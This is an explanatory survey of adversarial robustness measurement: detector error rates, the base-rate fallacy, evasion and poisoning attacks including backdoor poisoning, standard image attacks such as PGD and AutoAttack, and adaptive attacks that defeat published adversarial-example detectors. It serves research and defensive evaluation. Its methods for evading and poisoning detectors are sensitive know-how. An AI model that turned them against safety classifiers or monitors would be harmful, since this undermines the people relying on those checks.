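# Measuring adversarial robustness: untested evasion attacks and detector error rates under poisoning

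## Detectors, their two error rates, and the two kinds of attack

A detector is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and benign. Spam filters, antivirus scanners and network intrusion monitors are the oldest examples. Newer ones detect doctored images, or instructions hidden in a document for a language model to follow. Older detectors used rules that an expert wrote, while many now learn from labelled examples. Adversarial robustness is how well a detector keeps sorting inputs correctly while someone is trying to make it fail. To measure it, a tester has to count the detector's mistakes under attack.

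### From score to verdict

Most detectors give each input a score that rises with the signs of harm, flag inputs that score above a threshold, and let the rest through. SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, for example, scores each word in its training mail by how often it occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the word scores of a new message into one number. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe how the filter compares this number with two thresholds and labels the message spam, legitimate or "unsure". Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, simplify this to a two-way decision because, they argue, the only distinction that matters in most systems is whether the user sees the message.

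Two kinds of input and two verdicts make four outcomes. "Positive" means only that the detector flagged the input as harmful.

| | Harmful input | Benign input |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| Detector lets it through | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

The rates are ratios of the counts in these cells:

- The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN): the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags.
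- The false-negative rate (FNR) is FN / (TP + FN): the share of harmful inputs that it misses. It equals one minus the detection rate.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN): the share of benign inputs that it flags.

Lowering the threshold makes a detector catch more harmful inputs but also flag more benign ones, and raising it does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every threshold. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, notes that all ROC curves share their end points. Both rates are 1 if the detector flags everything and 0 if it flags nothing. A good curve has no dips between these points, because an operator can reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds' results by choosing between the thresholds at random. A detector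 that falls below that line performs worse than this random choice.

A published pair of rates is one point on this curve, determined by the threshold the researchers chose. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists setting the threshold on the test data as one of ten common pitfalls in the field. Real network traffic varies so much that an operator may be unable to reproduce the same point after deployment. The paper recommends setting the threshold on a separate validation set and leaving the test data alone until the end.

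### Why a false-positive rate of one per cent can be too high

Each error rate uses only one column of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of harmful to benign inputs. The person who has to act on the alarms cares about that ratio.

Suppose a scanner with a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 1% examines 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. It flags 900 of the malicious files and 1% of the 999,000 benign ones, which is 9,990 files. Of its 10,890 alarms, 900 are correct, so its precision, TP / (TP + FP), is about 8%. Catching all 1,000 malicious files would raise precision only to about 9%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% while still detecting 90% of malicious files would raise it to about 47%.

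People tend to overlook how rare the thing they are testing for is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrated it with a small hypothetical computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a more believable detection rate of 70%, the same FPR makes 58% of alarms real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would by then have learned to ignore them. He conceded that the starting frequencies were subjective, but the conclusion holds even if they are quite inaccurate, because benign records so greatly outnumber those left by intrusions.

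Detectors do not seem to have come close to Axelsson's target in the next two decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts most machine-learning intrusion detectors at an FPR of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. On his assumptions, an FPR of 1 in 100 means about 500 false alarms for every true one. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious commands produced far more false positives than expected on live data from numerous clients. It attributes the excess to the base rate and warns that tuning the model to produce fewer false alarms risks more misses.

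A ROC curve can look excellent even when about half of a detector's alarms are false. Arp and colleagues showed this with an artificial data set containing one harmful input for every hundred benign ones. Their example detector reaches 99% detection at 1% FPR, but it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. They recommend reporting precision alongside the detection rate, and comparing ROC curves only over the range of FPRs that an operator could tolerate.

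The effects of small errors described above arise without any interference. An attacker who raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% turns a usable detector into one that staff will probably switch off, without hiding any malicious files.

### Evasion and poisoning

A tester measures the two error rates on a sample and expects them to hold for later inputs. This is reasonable if the later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, an assumption called stationarity. Barreno and colleagues (2010) observe that an attacker can break this assumption by controlling some of the inputs the detector learns from, which is poisoning, or some of the inputs it has to classify, which is evasion.

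In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a detector that has already been trained. Kozák and Jureček (2025) define this formally in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*. Let *f* be a detector that returns 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The attacker starts from a malicious file *x* with *f*(*x*) = 1 and looks for a change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) = 0, usually keeping δ small so that the file still works and arouses no suspicion. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Kozák and Jureček also define a benign adversarial example, which is a harmless program with *f*(*x*) = 0 that has been altered so that *f*(*x* + δ) = 1. Malicious adversarial examples raise the FNR and benign ones raise the FPR, so a test with only malicious ones does not measure how much an attack can raise the FPR.

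For an image, the plus sign means ordinary addition, and δ is a list of small adjustments to pixel values. For software, it refers more loosely to a change in the input. A program must still run after the change, and a network packet must still obey its protocol, so methods from image research often produce invalid programs or packets. Evasion attacks are therefore grouped into families by how they change the input. For example, small pixel changes form one family and rotations form another.

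In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters data that the defender will use. Training on the altered set gives a different detector, *f′*, which disagrees with *f* on at least some inputs. The contamination rate is the share of the data that the attacker controls. Such control is realistic because spam filters and intrusion monitors retrain periodically on whatever data they receive, some of which comes from attackers.

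The standard vocabulary now comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2 E2025. It separates poisoning attacks by their effect. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the verdict on only a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to give a wrong verdict whenever an input carries a particular pattern, so the attacker needs to control both training data and later inputs. A fourth type, model poisoning, alters the model's parameters directly.

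Here poisoning means tampering with training, calibration or test data. NIST confines the term to the training stage, which is too narrow for measuring error rates. A defender also needs calibration data to set the threshold and test data to check the result, and an attacker who reaches either can change the measured rates without changing what the model has learned. Huang and colleagues partly allow for this by formalizing the attack as a game in which the attacker has one procedure for contaminating the training set and another for contaminating the evaluation set. The second procedure also covers ordinary evasion.

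### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

An attacker with white-box knowledge knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the settings. An attacker with black-box knowledge knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and justify white-box testing as a way to find the worst case. Hiding a system's details gives only modest protection, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that evades a classifier.

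An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. It takes effort as well as knowledge, since a researcher with full access to a model may still run an off-the-shelf attack that ignores the defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, and they call for tests with strong adaptive attacks. Arp and colleagues agree, and recommend white-box attacks where possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

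NIST's taxonomy also lists six capabilities. One of them, the label limit, is really a restriction.

| Capability | What it means | Attacks that involve it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or alters some training samples | Data poisoning |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of those samples | Clean-label poisoning |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Evasion, backdoors |
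| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees labels or scores | Black-box evasion, many privacy attacks |
| Model control | The attacker alters the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Source code control | The attacker alters the training code or a library it uses | Some backdoors |

The label limit matters a great deal for malware. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside method determine whether it is labeled malicious or benign in the training data. The attacker therefore has to work with correctly labeled samples.

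Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals. An integrity violation forces the system to produce the outputs the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable access to the service. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. It involves no wrong verdicts, but a stolen model can help an attacker prepare an evasion attack.

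Readers who move between this taxonomy and the older security literature need some care, because the same words meant something closer to the outcome table. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, defined an integrity attack as one that causes false negatives, and an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. Huang and colleagues kept that wording in 2011, and Kozák and Jureček still use it. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues is a little different: there availability attacks work "usually via false positives". (These older papers also call poisoning "causative" and attacks on a finished detector "exploratory".)

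NIST's availability category is broader than any of these. It includes energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down or increase its power consumption and need not change a verdict. NIST and Barreno and colleagues can also classify the same attack differently. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a merchant who wants a detector to block a competitor's customers as intruders. They class this as an availability attack because it works through false positives. Under NIST's definitions it looks more like an integrity violation, because the detector is producing the verdicts the merchant wants. When measuring an attack, it is safer to state which error rate changes and in which direction.

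### Two gaps in the usual evaluation

The first gap concerns evasion. Most papers that propose a defence test it against a few standard published attacks, chiefly FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, and the resulting FNR may not hold for other families of attack. Real attackers do not seem to limit themselves to this standard set. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and others of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which the researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The sample is biased because it excludes attacks that fooled the detector completely, but it shows that attackers use simple changes outside the standard set against a deployed product.

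Papers also commonly ignore attackers altogether. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years, with two reviewers per paper, and found that more than half had an inappropriate threat model, at least in part. This figure gives only a rough idea of how often papers neglect either evasion or poisoning alone, because the category combines the two and they chose the papers as representative examples, not at random.

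The second gap is that testers measure both error rates on data they assume is clean. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals availability poisoning, because the damage is large. That seems right as long as the attacker cannot influence the monitoring data. But monitoring helps little against targeted poisoning. If a detector misses 100 of 1,000 malicious test files, its FNR is 10%. If it also misses the one file the attacker cares about, the FNR rises only to 10.1%. More likely, that file is not in the test set, and the measured rate does not change.

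In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed a partial answer, though they described their defences as speculative. The defender would keep a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points that resemble them, and run the detector on it after each round of training. An unusually high number of misses would suggest that someone had tampered with the training data. This is an early form of the trusted test set that a sound measurement needs, meaning test data whose origin and labels the attacker cannot influence. Their version is designed to catch misses. Checking the FPR also requires trusted benign inputs, which may be harder to obtain because a defender can store old intrusions but has to collect fresh benign traffic from the same open channels that the attacker uses.

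## Image classifiers: the standard attacks and the attacks outside them

Most defence papers run the attacks FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, which all come from research on image classifiers. These classifiers name the object in a picture and do not flag harm, so they have no false positives or false negatives. Researchers instead report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

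Robust accuracy also works for a detector if the tester measures it separately on harmful and benign inputs. On harmful inputs, it is one minus the FNR under attack, and on benign inputs, it is one minus the FPR under attack. If a test set holds equal numbers of both, a pooled robust accuracy of 60% could mean that both error rates are 40%, or that the detector misses 80% of harmful inputs and raises no false alarms.

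### Norms and budgets

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attack adds a list δ of 3,072 adjustments. An attacker with no limits could simply swap in a different picture, so researchers cap the size of δ, which they measure with a norm:

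- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, the sum of all changes.
- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0 (strictly speaking not a norm).

The cap on a perturbation's size is called the budget, ε, and a perturbation δ is norm-bounded if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the other customary budgets. For CIFAR-10 they are 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they are 4/255 for L∞, 3.0 for L2 and 40 for L1.

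Each norm permits changes that the others forbid. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget, but the change has an L2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget, and an L1 size of about 96, eight times the L1 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 fits the L2 and L1 budgets but is about 16 times the L∞ budget. A classifier that withstands one of these attacks can still fail against the other.

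Researchers chose norms to represent changes that people would not notice. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) reports a growing dispute over whether norms are meaningful outside images, or even for images. Norms don't always match what people see. For example, shifting a photograph of a picket fence sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer, but it can change a large share of the pixel values by far more than any of these budgets allows.

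### How the standard attacks search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It uses the model's loss, *L*, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label *y*. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. FGSM leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
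3. Move every value by the full budget ε in that direction, and cut off anything that leaves the range from 0 to 1.

In symbols, *x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)). The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry because, under an L∞ bound, changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this single step would be the best possible attack. Real losses are nonlinear, so a full step can overshoot.

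Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient before each one. It starts at a random point within the budget. At each step, it moves every value by a small amount α, then projects the result back into the permitted region. For L∞, projection means moving any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Sheatsley and colleagues note that PGD without the random start is the Basic Iterative Method, which is FGSM applied repeatedly. The random start helps because a search can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even though a better attack exists elsewhere.

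The attack that Carlini and Wagner devised looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + *c* · max(*z*_y − max_{i≠y} *z*_i, 0),

where *z* holds the model's raw scores for each class (its logits) on the altered image. The second term is positive while the model still prefers the correct label and drops to zero once it does not. The constant *c* sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a wrong answer.

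All of these searches can fail because the tester chose a poor step size or stopped too soon, and the defence then looks better than it is. AutoAttack was a response to this problem. It runs four attacks one after another, with settings that the tester does not have to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. It tries to raise cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
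- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB-T looks for a small perturbation by stepping towards the model's decision boundary and biasing each step back towards the original image. The T stands for "targeted": it tries particular wrong labels in turn.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches and keeps those that help, judging by the model's output scores alone.

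Using two losses matters because a defence can make cross-entropy useless to an attacker without making the model more robust. Suppose a model's three highest logits are 6 for the correct class, then 4 and 1. The correct class gets a probability of about 88%, which leaves the loss a usable gradient. If the defender multiplies every logit by ten, every prediction stays the same, but the probability rises to within a few billionths of 1 and the gradient almost vanishes. The DLR loss divides the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the first and third logits. It is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4 before the scaling and −(60 − 40)/(60 − 10) = −0.4 after it, so the search can continue. Square Attack is included in case a model's gradients mislead the search in other ways.

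RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for robust image classifiers, scores models with AutoAttack. The score is the percentage of test images that a model labels correctly both before the attack and after all four of its components, at one fixed L∞ or L2 budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models, many of them from RobustBench. Two models shared the highest L∞ score, 67.8%, at a budget of 8/255, which lets the attack shift each pixel value by up to eight levels. Even these two models failed on nearly a third of the images, which are small photographs in ten easy classes. The study used 1,000 images and a selection of models, so the top score on the leaderboard may be higher.

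### More attacks within the same bounds

Sheatsley and colleagues created new attacks by splitting known ones into components and recombining them. They observed that every attack has a "surface", which determines what changes look promising, and a "traveler", which moves across it. A surface combines one of four losses, one of three ways of weighting input features (including no weighting), and one of three norms, which gives 36 possible surfaces. A traveler uses one of four optimisers, with or without a random start and with or without rewriting the variables to keep values in range, which gives 16 possible travelers. Together these make 576 attacks. Eight already had names, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and 568 were new.

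The study tested 576 attacks on seven data sets, against models with and without training for robustness, and measured how much computation each attack used as well as its distortion. It compared them with a hypothetical attack that always matches the best of the 576 at each budget. The best attack depended heavily on the data, the norm and whether the model had robust training, so a defence that survives PGD on images may well fail against a close relative of PGD on network traffic. All 576 attacks are norm-bounded and use the model's gradients, so the study covers a few attack families very thoroughly but includes no rotations, fog or cropping.

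AttackBench (2025) grades attacks by running a pool of them under the same query limit and recording, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These minimum distances form an attack frontier, the lowest curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget that the pool can produce. An attack's optimality index is the area between its own curve and a flat line at the model's clean accuracy, divided by the same area for the frontier. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the pool did better at any perturbation budget.

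The index doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. It also scores each attack separately, although one attack may succeed on exactly the images where another fails. Scionis and colleagues therefore built ensembles. They used seven attacks that look for minimum perturbations, in versions with random restarts and chosen wrong labels, and measured computation in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model. Their algorithm repeatedly allocates more queries to whichever attack gains the most optimality per query. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

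Over the whole range of budgets, the largest ensembles equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞. This comparison slightly favors the ensembles, because AutoAttack produces a result for one budget at a time and the researchers had to draw its curve through ten points. At AutoAttack's own reference budgets, where the comparison is fairer, the ensembles did at least as well on all 13 models under L2, with an average gain of 1.5 points. The largest gain was on an ImageNet model whose robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞, the ensembles did at least as well on only five models, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack therefore seems to miss little that other gradient attacks could find under L∞ at the usual budgets.

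Its weakness is that a score at one budget under one norm does not carry over to others. When the researchers varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Changing the norm had larger effects, as these CIFAR-10 results at the customary budgets show (robust accuracy in per cent, from the 12,000-query ensembles):

| Norm used in training | Under L1 | Under L2 | Under L∞ |
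|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| L2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| L1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| L0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The models differ in more than their training norm, but the top two rows are fairly comparable because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same research group. The first scores 13 points higher than the second on an L∞ leaderboard, but its accuracy under L1 attacks is only 4.4%. The model ranked highest for L∞ robustness in the study reaches only 7.8% under L1 attacks.

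These figures are all upper limits on robustness, because the damaging changes found by the tested attacks do exist, and attacks that nobody ran might find more. More queries can only lower the curve. Similarly, a detector's measured FNR under attack is a lower limit on its true worst-case FNR.

### Fog, snow and warped images

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, had already tried 32 attacks of five types on models trained to resist some of them. They concluded that a tester needs a wide range of perturbation sizes to tell whether robustness to one type carries over to another. Their follow-up paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), developed this work into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. An attack is "unforeseen" if the defender has not trained on it. The paper gives the practical example of advertisers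 who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper and enlarged the benchmark to nineteen attacks outside the norms, eighteen of them new. Each attack has the form *x′* = *A*(*x*, δ). Here *A* is a function that draws a distortion on the image, and δ holds the settings of that distortion instead of changes to pixels. The budget applies to the settings. Because *A* is differentiable, the attacker can run ordinary PGD on δ. Three examples show what the settings are:

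- Fog uses the diamond-square algorithm, a graphics method that builds cloud-like textures by adding offsets at finer and finer scales. Ordinary simulated fog draws the offsets at random, while the attack optimises them.
- Snow scatters flakes at random positions. In the first version of the benchmark, the attack then adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Elastic gives every pixel a small arrow and fills the pixel with the colour found at the arrow's tip. The attack optimises the arrows and smooths them, so that neighbouring pixels move together and the picture bends without tearing.

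Optimising these attacks makes them more damaging. Kang and colleagues found that faint, optimised snowflakes exposed more errors than heavy random snow. Kaufmann and colleagues found that unoptimised versions of their attacks did only moderate damage and gave results similar to ImageNet-C, an established test with random weather and noise. Passing a test with random fog is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can withstand fog optimised by an attacker.

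The first version of ImageNet-UA scored a model *M* against an attack *A* by its Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

UAR(*A*) = 100 × Σ Acc(*A*, εₖ, *M*) / Σ ATA(*A*, εₖ), summed over six distortion sizes ε₁ to ε₆.

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy that a reference network reached against the same attack at the same size after training on images altered by that attack (adversarial training). Dividing by ATA makes scores comparable across weak and strong attacks. According to OpenAI, where some of the team worked, a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence trained against that attack in advance. The mUAR is the mean score over six attacks (L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor).

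Both the six sizes and the mean turned out to matter. A model trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist Elastic when the warping was slight, and failed when it was stronger. The more striking result concerned L∞ training, the most popular defence. Kang and colleagues trained the same network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with increasing L∞ budgets, given here in colour levels out of 255:

| Training budget | Accuracy without attack (%) | UAR for L∞ | mUAR |
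|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The two scores rise together up to a budget of 4, but between 4 and 16 the L∞ score rises 17 points while the mUAR falls almost 5. A researcher who tested only with L∞ attacks would pick the model trained at 16 and miss the drop in mUAR. Models trained against L2 attacks did better on unforeseen attacks, with an mUAR of up to 50.7. Training against both L∞ and L2 attacks took twice the computing power and reached only 50.9.

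### The UA2 score and what it averages away

Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the UAR with a simpler measure, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2. They picked eight of the nineteen attacks for their variety and their effect on models of different sizes. Elastic, Snow and JPEG are among them, and Fog is not. JPEG alters the image in the compressed form that the file format uses. Gabor covers it with striped noise, and Wood with concentric rings like those in timber. Glitch shifts the colours of horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, and Pixel makes parts of the picture blocky. UA2 is the plain average of the model's accuracy under these eight attacks:

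UA2 = (1/8) × Σ Acc(*A*, ε_A, *f*).

Each of the eight attacks has low, medium and high settings. The headline score uses the medium setting, and a human study checked that the altered pictures kept their meaning. The attacker has full access to the model, and the defender may not train on these attacks or block gradients.

The table gives results for full ImageNet, in per cent. The L∞ figures come from PGD at 4/255 and might be lower under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

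| Model and training | No attack | L∞ | UA2 | Weakest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L∞ at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ at 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-base, L∞ at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) |
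| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |

Norm-bounded training gives partial protection. It raised the UA2 of a ResNet-50, an older network that many studies use as a baseline, from 1.6% to 10.0% with L∞ and to 13.9% with L2, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 20 points. Kaufmann and colleagues found that robustness inside and outside the norms is correlated across models. However, ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network trained on a larger data set, misclassifies every image under the L∞ attack and still has a higher UA2 than either robust ResNet-50. The best model in the study, DINOv2, scored well because of large-scale pre-training on unlabelled images, not adversarial training.

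Some methods improved on norm-bounded training alone. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, L∞ training at 4/255 gave a UA2 of 37.3%, and PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, gave 15.0%. Combining them gave 45.1% and slightly better accuracy on unaltered images than L∞ training alone. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training against changes limited by an estimate of how different the altered image looks to people raised the score from 22.6% to 26.2%. That estimate comes from the hidden layers of another image classifier, so it only approximates human judgement, though more closely than a norm does.

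The average is the accuracy to expect if attackers choose among the eight methods at random, but a real attacker would try whichever works. The ConvNeXt-base model with L∞ training has a UA2 of 22.3%, but an attacker who uses Kaleidoscope reduces its accuracy to 2.5%. For DINOv2 the corresponding figures are 27.7% and 14.2%. Even the last column overstates robustness, since the attacker can pick a different method for each image, and the model will misclassify some images under Snow that it classifies correctly under Kaleidoscope.

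MultiRobustBench, which Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues published in 2023, puts more weight on the worst case. It tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded changes, spatial distortions and colour shifts, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved over earlier defences, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst attack. The worst-case result depends partly on the highest strengths tested, so it is not directly comparable with a score at one moderate strength.

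### Can a finite list stand in for all attacks?

Much recent benchmarking is still limited to norm-bounded attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven data sets and measured worst-case robustness with four common attacks. It focused mainly on probabilistic robustness, a measure from earlier research that gives the chance that a classification stays correct when the input changes at random within a norm ball. This measure is more useful for studying sensor noise than security, because an attacker searches for the rare failures that random sampling would almost never hit. The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues are norm-bounded too, though the researchers say their method would also accept patches or changes to an image's meaning.

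Nobody can list every way to alter a picture without changing what it shows, so testing eight distortions from outside the norms still leaves attacks untested, as testing four norm-bounded attacks did. Kang and colleagues concede that their suite gives no exhaustive guarantee. They defend it as a varied test of whether robustness generalises, like the tests with unfamiliar data that researchers use elsewhere in machine learning.

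The weak point in that defence is that the eight attacks in UA2 are not a random sample. A tester who estimates an error rate from a random sample of files can say how far off the estimate is likely to be, but can't do the same with an average over the UA2 attacks. Researchers chose those attacks partly because they are differentiable and easy to optimise, and the choice affects the results. In the table above, the ConvNeXt-base model with L∞ training beats ConvNeXt-V2-large by 22.3% to 19.2%. If JPEG is left out of the average, ConvNeXt-V2-large leads by about 21.9% to 20.0%.

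Publication also weakens the test, because the attacks are no longer unforeseen once a defender has read the paper. Kang and colleagues ask researchers not to train on the test attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues set aside the other eleven of their nineteen attacks for tuning defences. Both measures depend on defenders following the rules. Even an honest team that checks its UA2 after every change will gradually fit its defence to the eight test attacks.

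Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Robustness Against Single Attack Types*, respond by replacing the single robustness score with three separate goals. Simultaneous robustness means that one model withstands every attack in a known set. Unforeseen robustness means that it withstands attacks the defender did not know about during training. Continual adaptive robustness means that the defender updates the model to withstand each new attack discovered after deployment.

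This answers part of the objection. A claim of simultaneous robustness can be tested completely, because it covers only the attacks it names, and the right figure for it is the worst case over that list. A high score on held-out attacks supports a claim of unforeseen robustness but can't prove it, though a low score is enough to refute it. Under the continual goal, some attack is expected to get through eventually, so a tester would have to measure how many harmful inputs the detector misses before it is updated and whether the update weakens it against older attacks. Poisoning also becomes a problem again, because attackers supply the examples used in each update.

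## Detectors tested by attackers who know how they work

A robust classifier has to name an altered picture correctly. Around 2017, many researchers turned to building programs that detect altered pictures and refuse to classify them, which looked easier. For these detectors, the harmful inputs are adversarial images and the benign inputs are ordinary ones.

The detector works alongside a classifier, so an attacker has to fool both. A test that attacks only the classifier measures the false negative rate against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. An adaptive attack targets both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that defenders who change their defence after such a test need to test it again with a new attack. They also recommend running several attacks and counting the most damaging one for each image.

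### Ten detectors re-tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, a white-box attacker, and a gray-box attacker who knew how the defender had trained the detector but didn't have its parameters or the exact training data.

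Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them, largely because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images altered by FGSM or another simple method. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that the two researchers could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another detector checks an image at several layers and rejects it if any check fails. Its designers had reported that the first check caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. When re-tested on digits, that check caught 62% of adversarial images and wrongly rejected 37% of ordinary ones. Each further check adds false positives, so the whole detector rejected 92% of ordinary digits.

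The table shows how four detectors performed against an attacker who took them into account. Distortion is the average L2 size of the change to the input, compared with the change needed to fool an undefended classifier.

| Detector | Images | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% caught | Evaded, 10% more distortion |
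| The same | CIFAR-10 | 70% caught at 40% FPR | Evaded, under 5% more distortion |
| Network reading the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught at 28% FPR | Evaded, 34% more distortion |
| Comparison with the features of training images | MNIST | Caught, no rate given | Evaded, 86% more distortion |
| Agreement between randomised copies of the classifier | MNIST | 75% caught | Evaded, 80% more distortion |
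| The same | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | Evaded, about five times the distortion |

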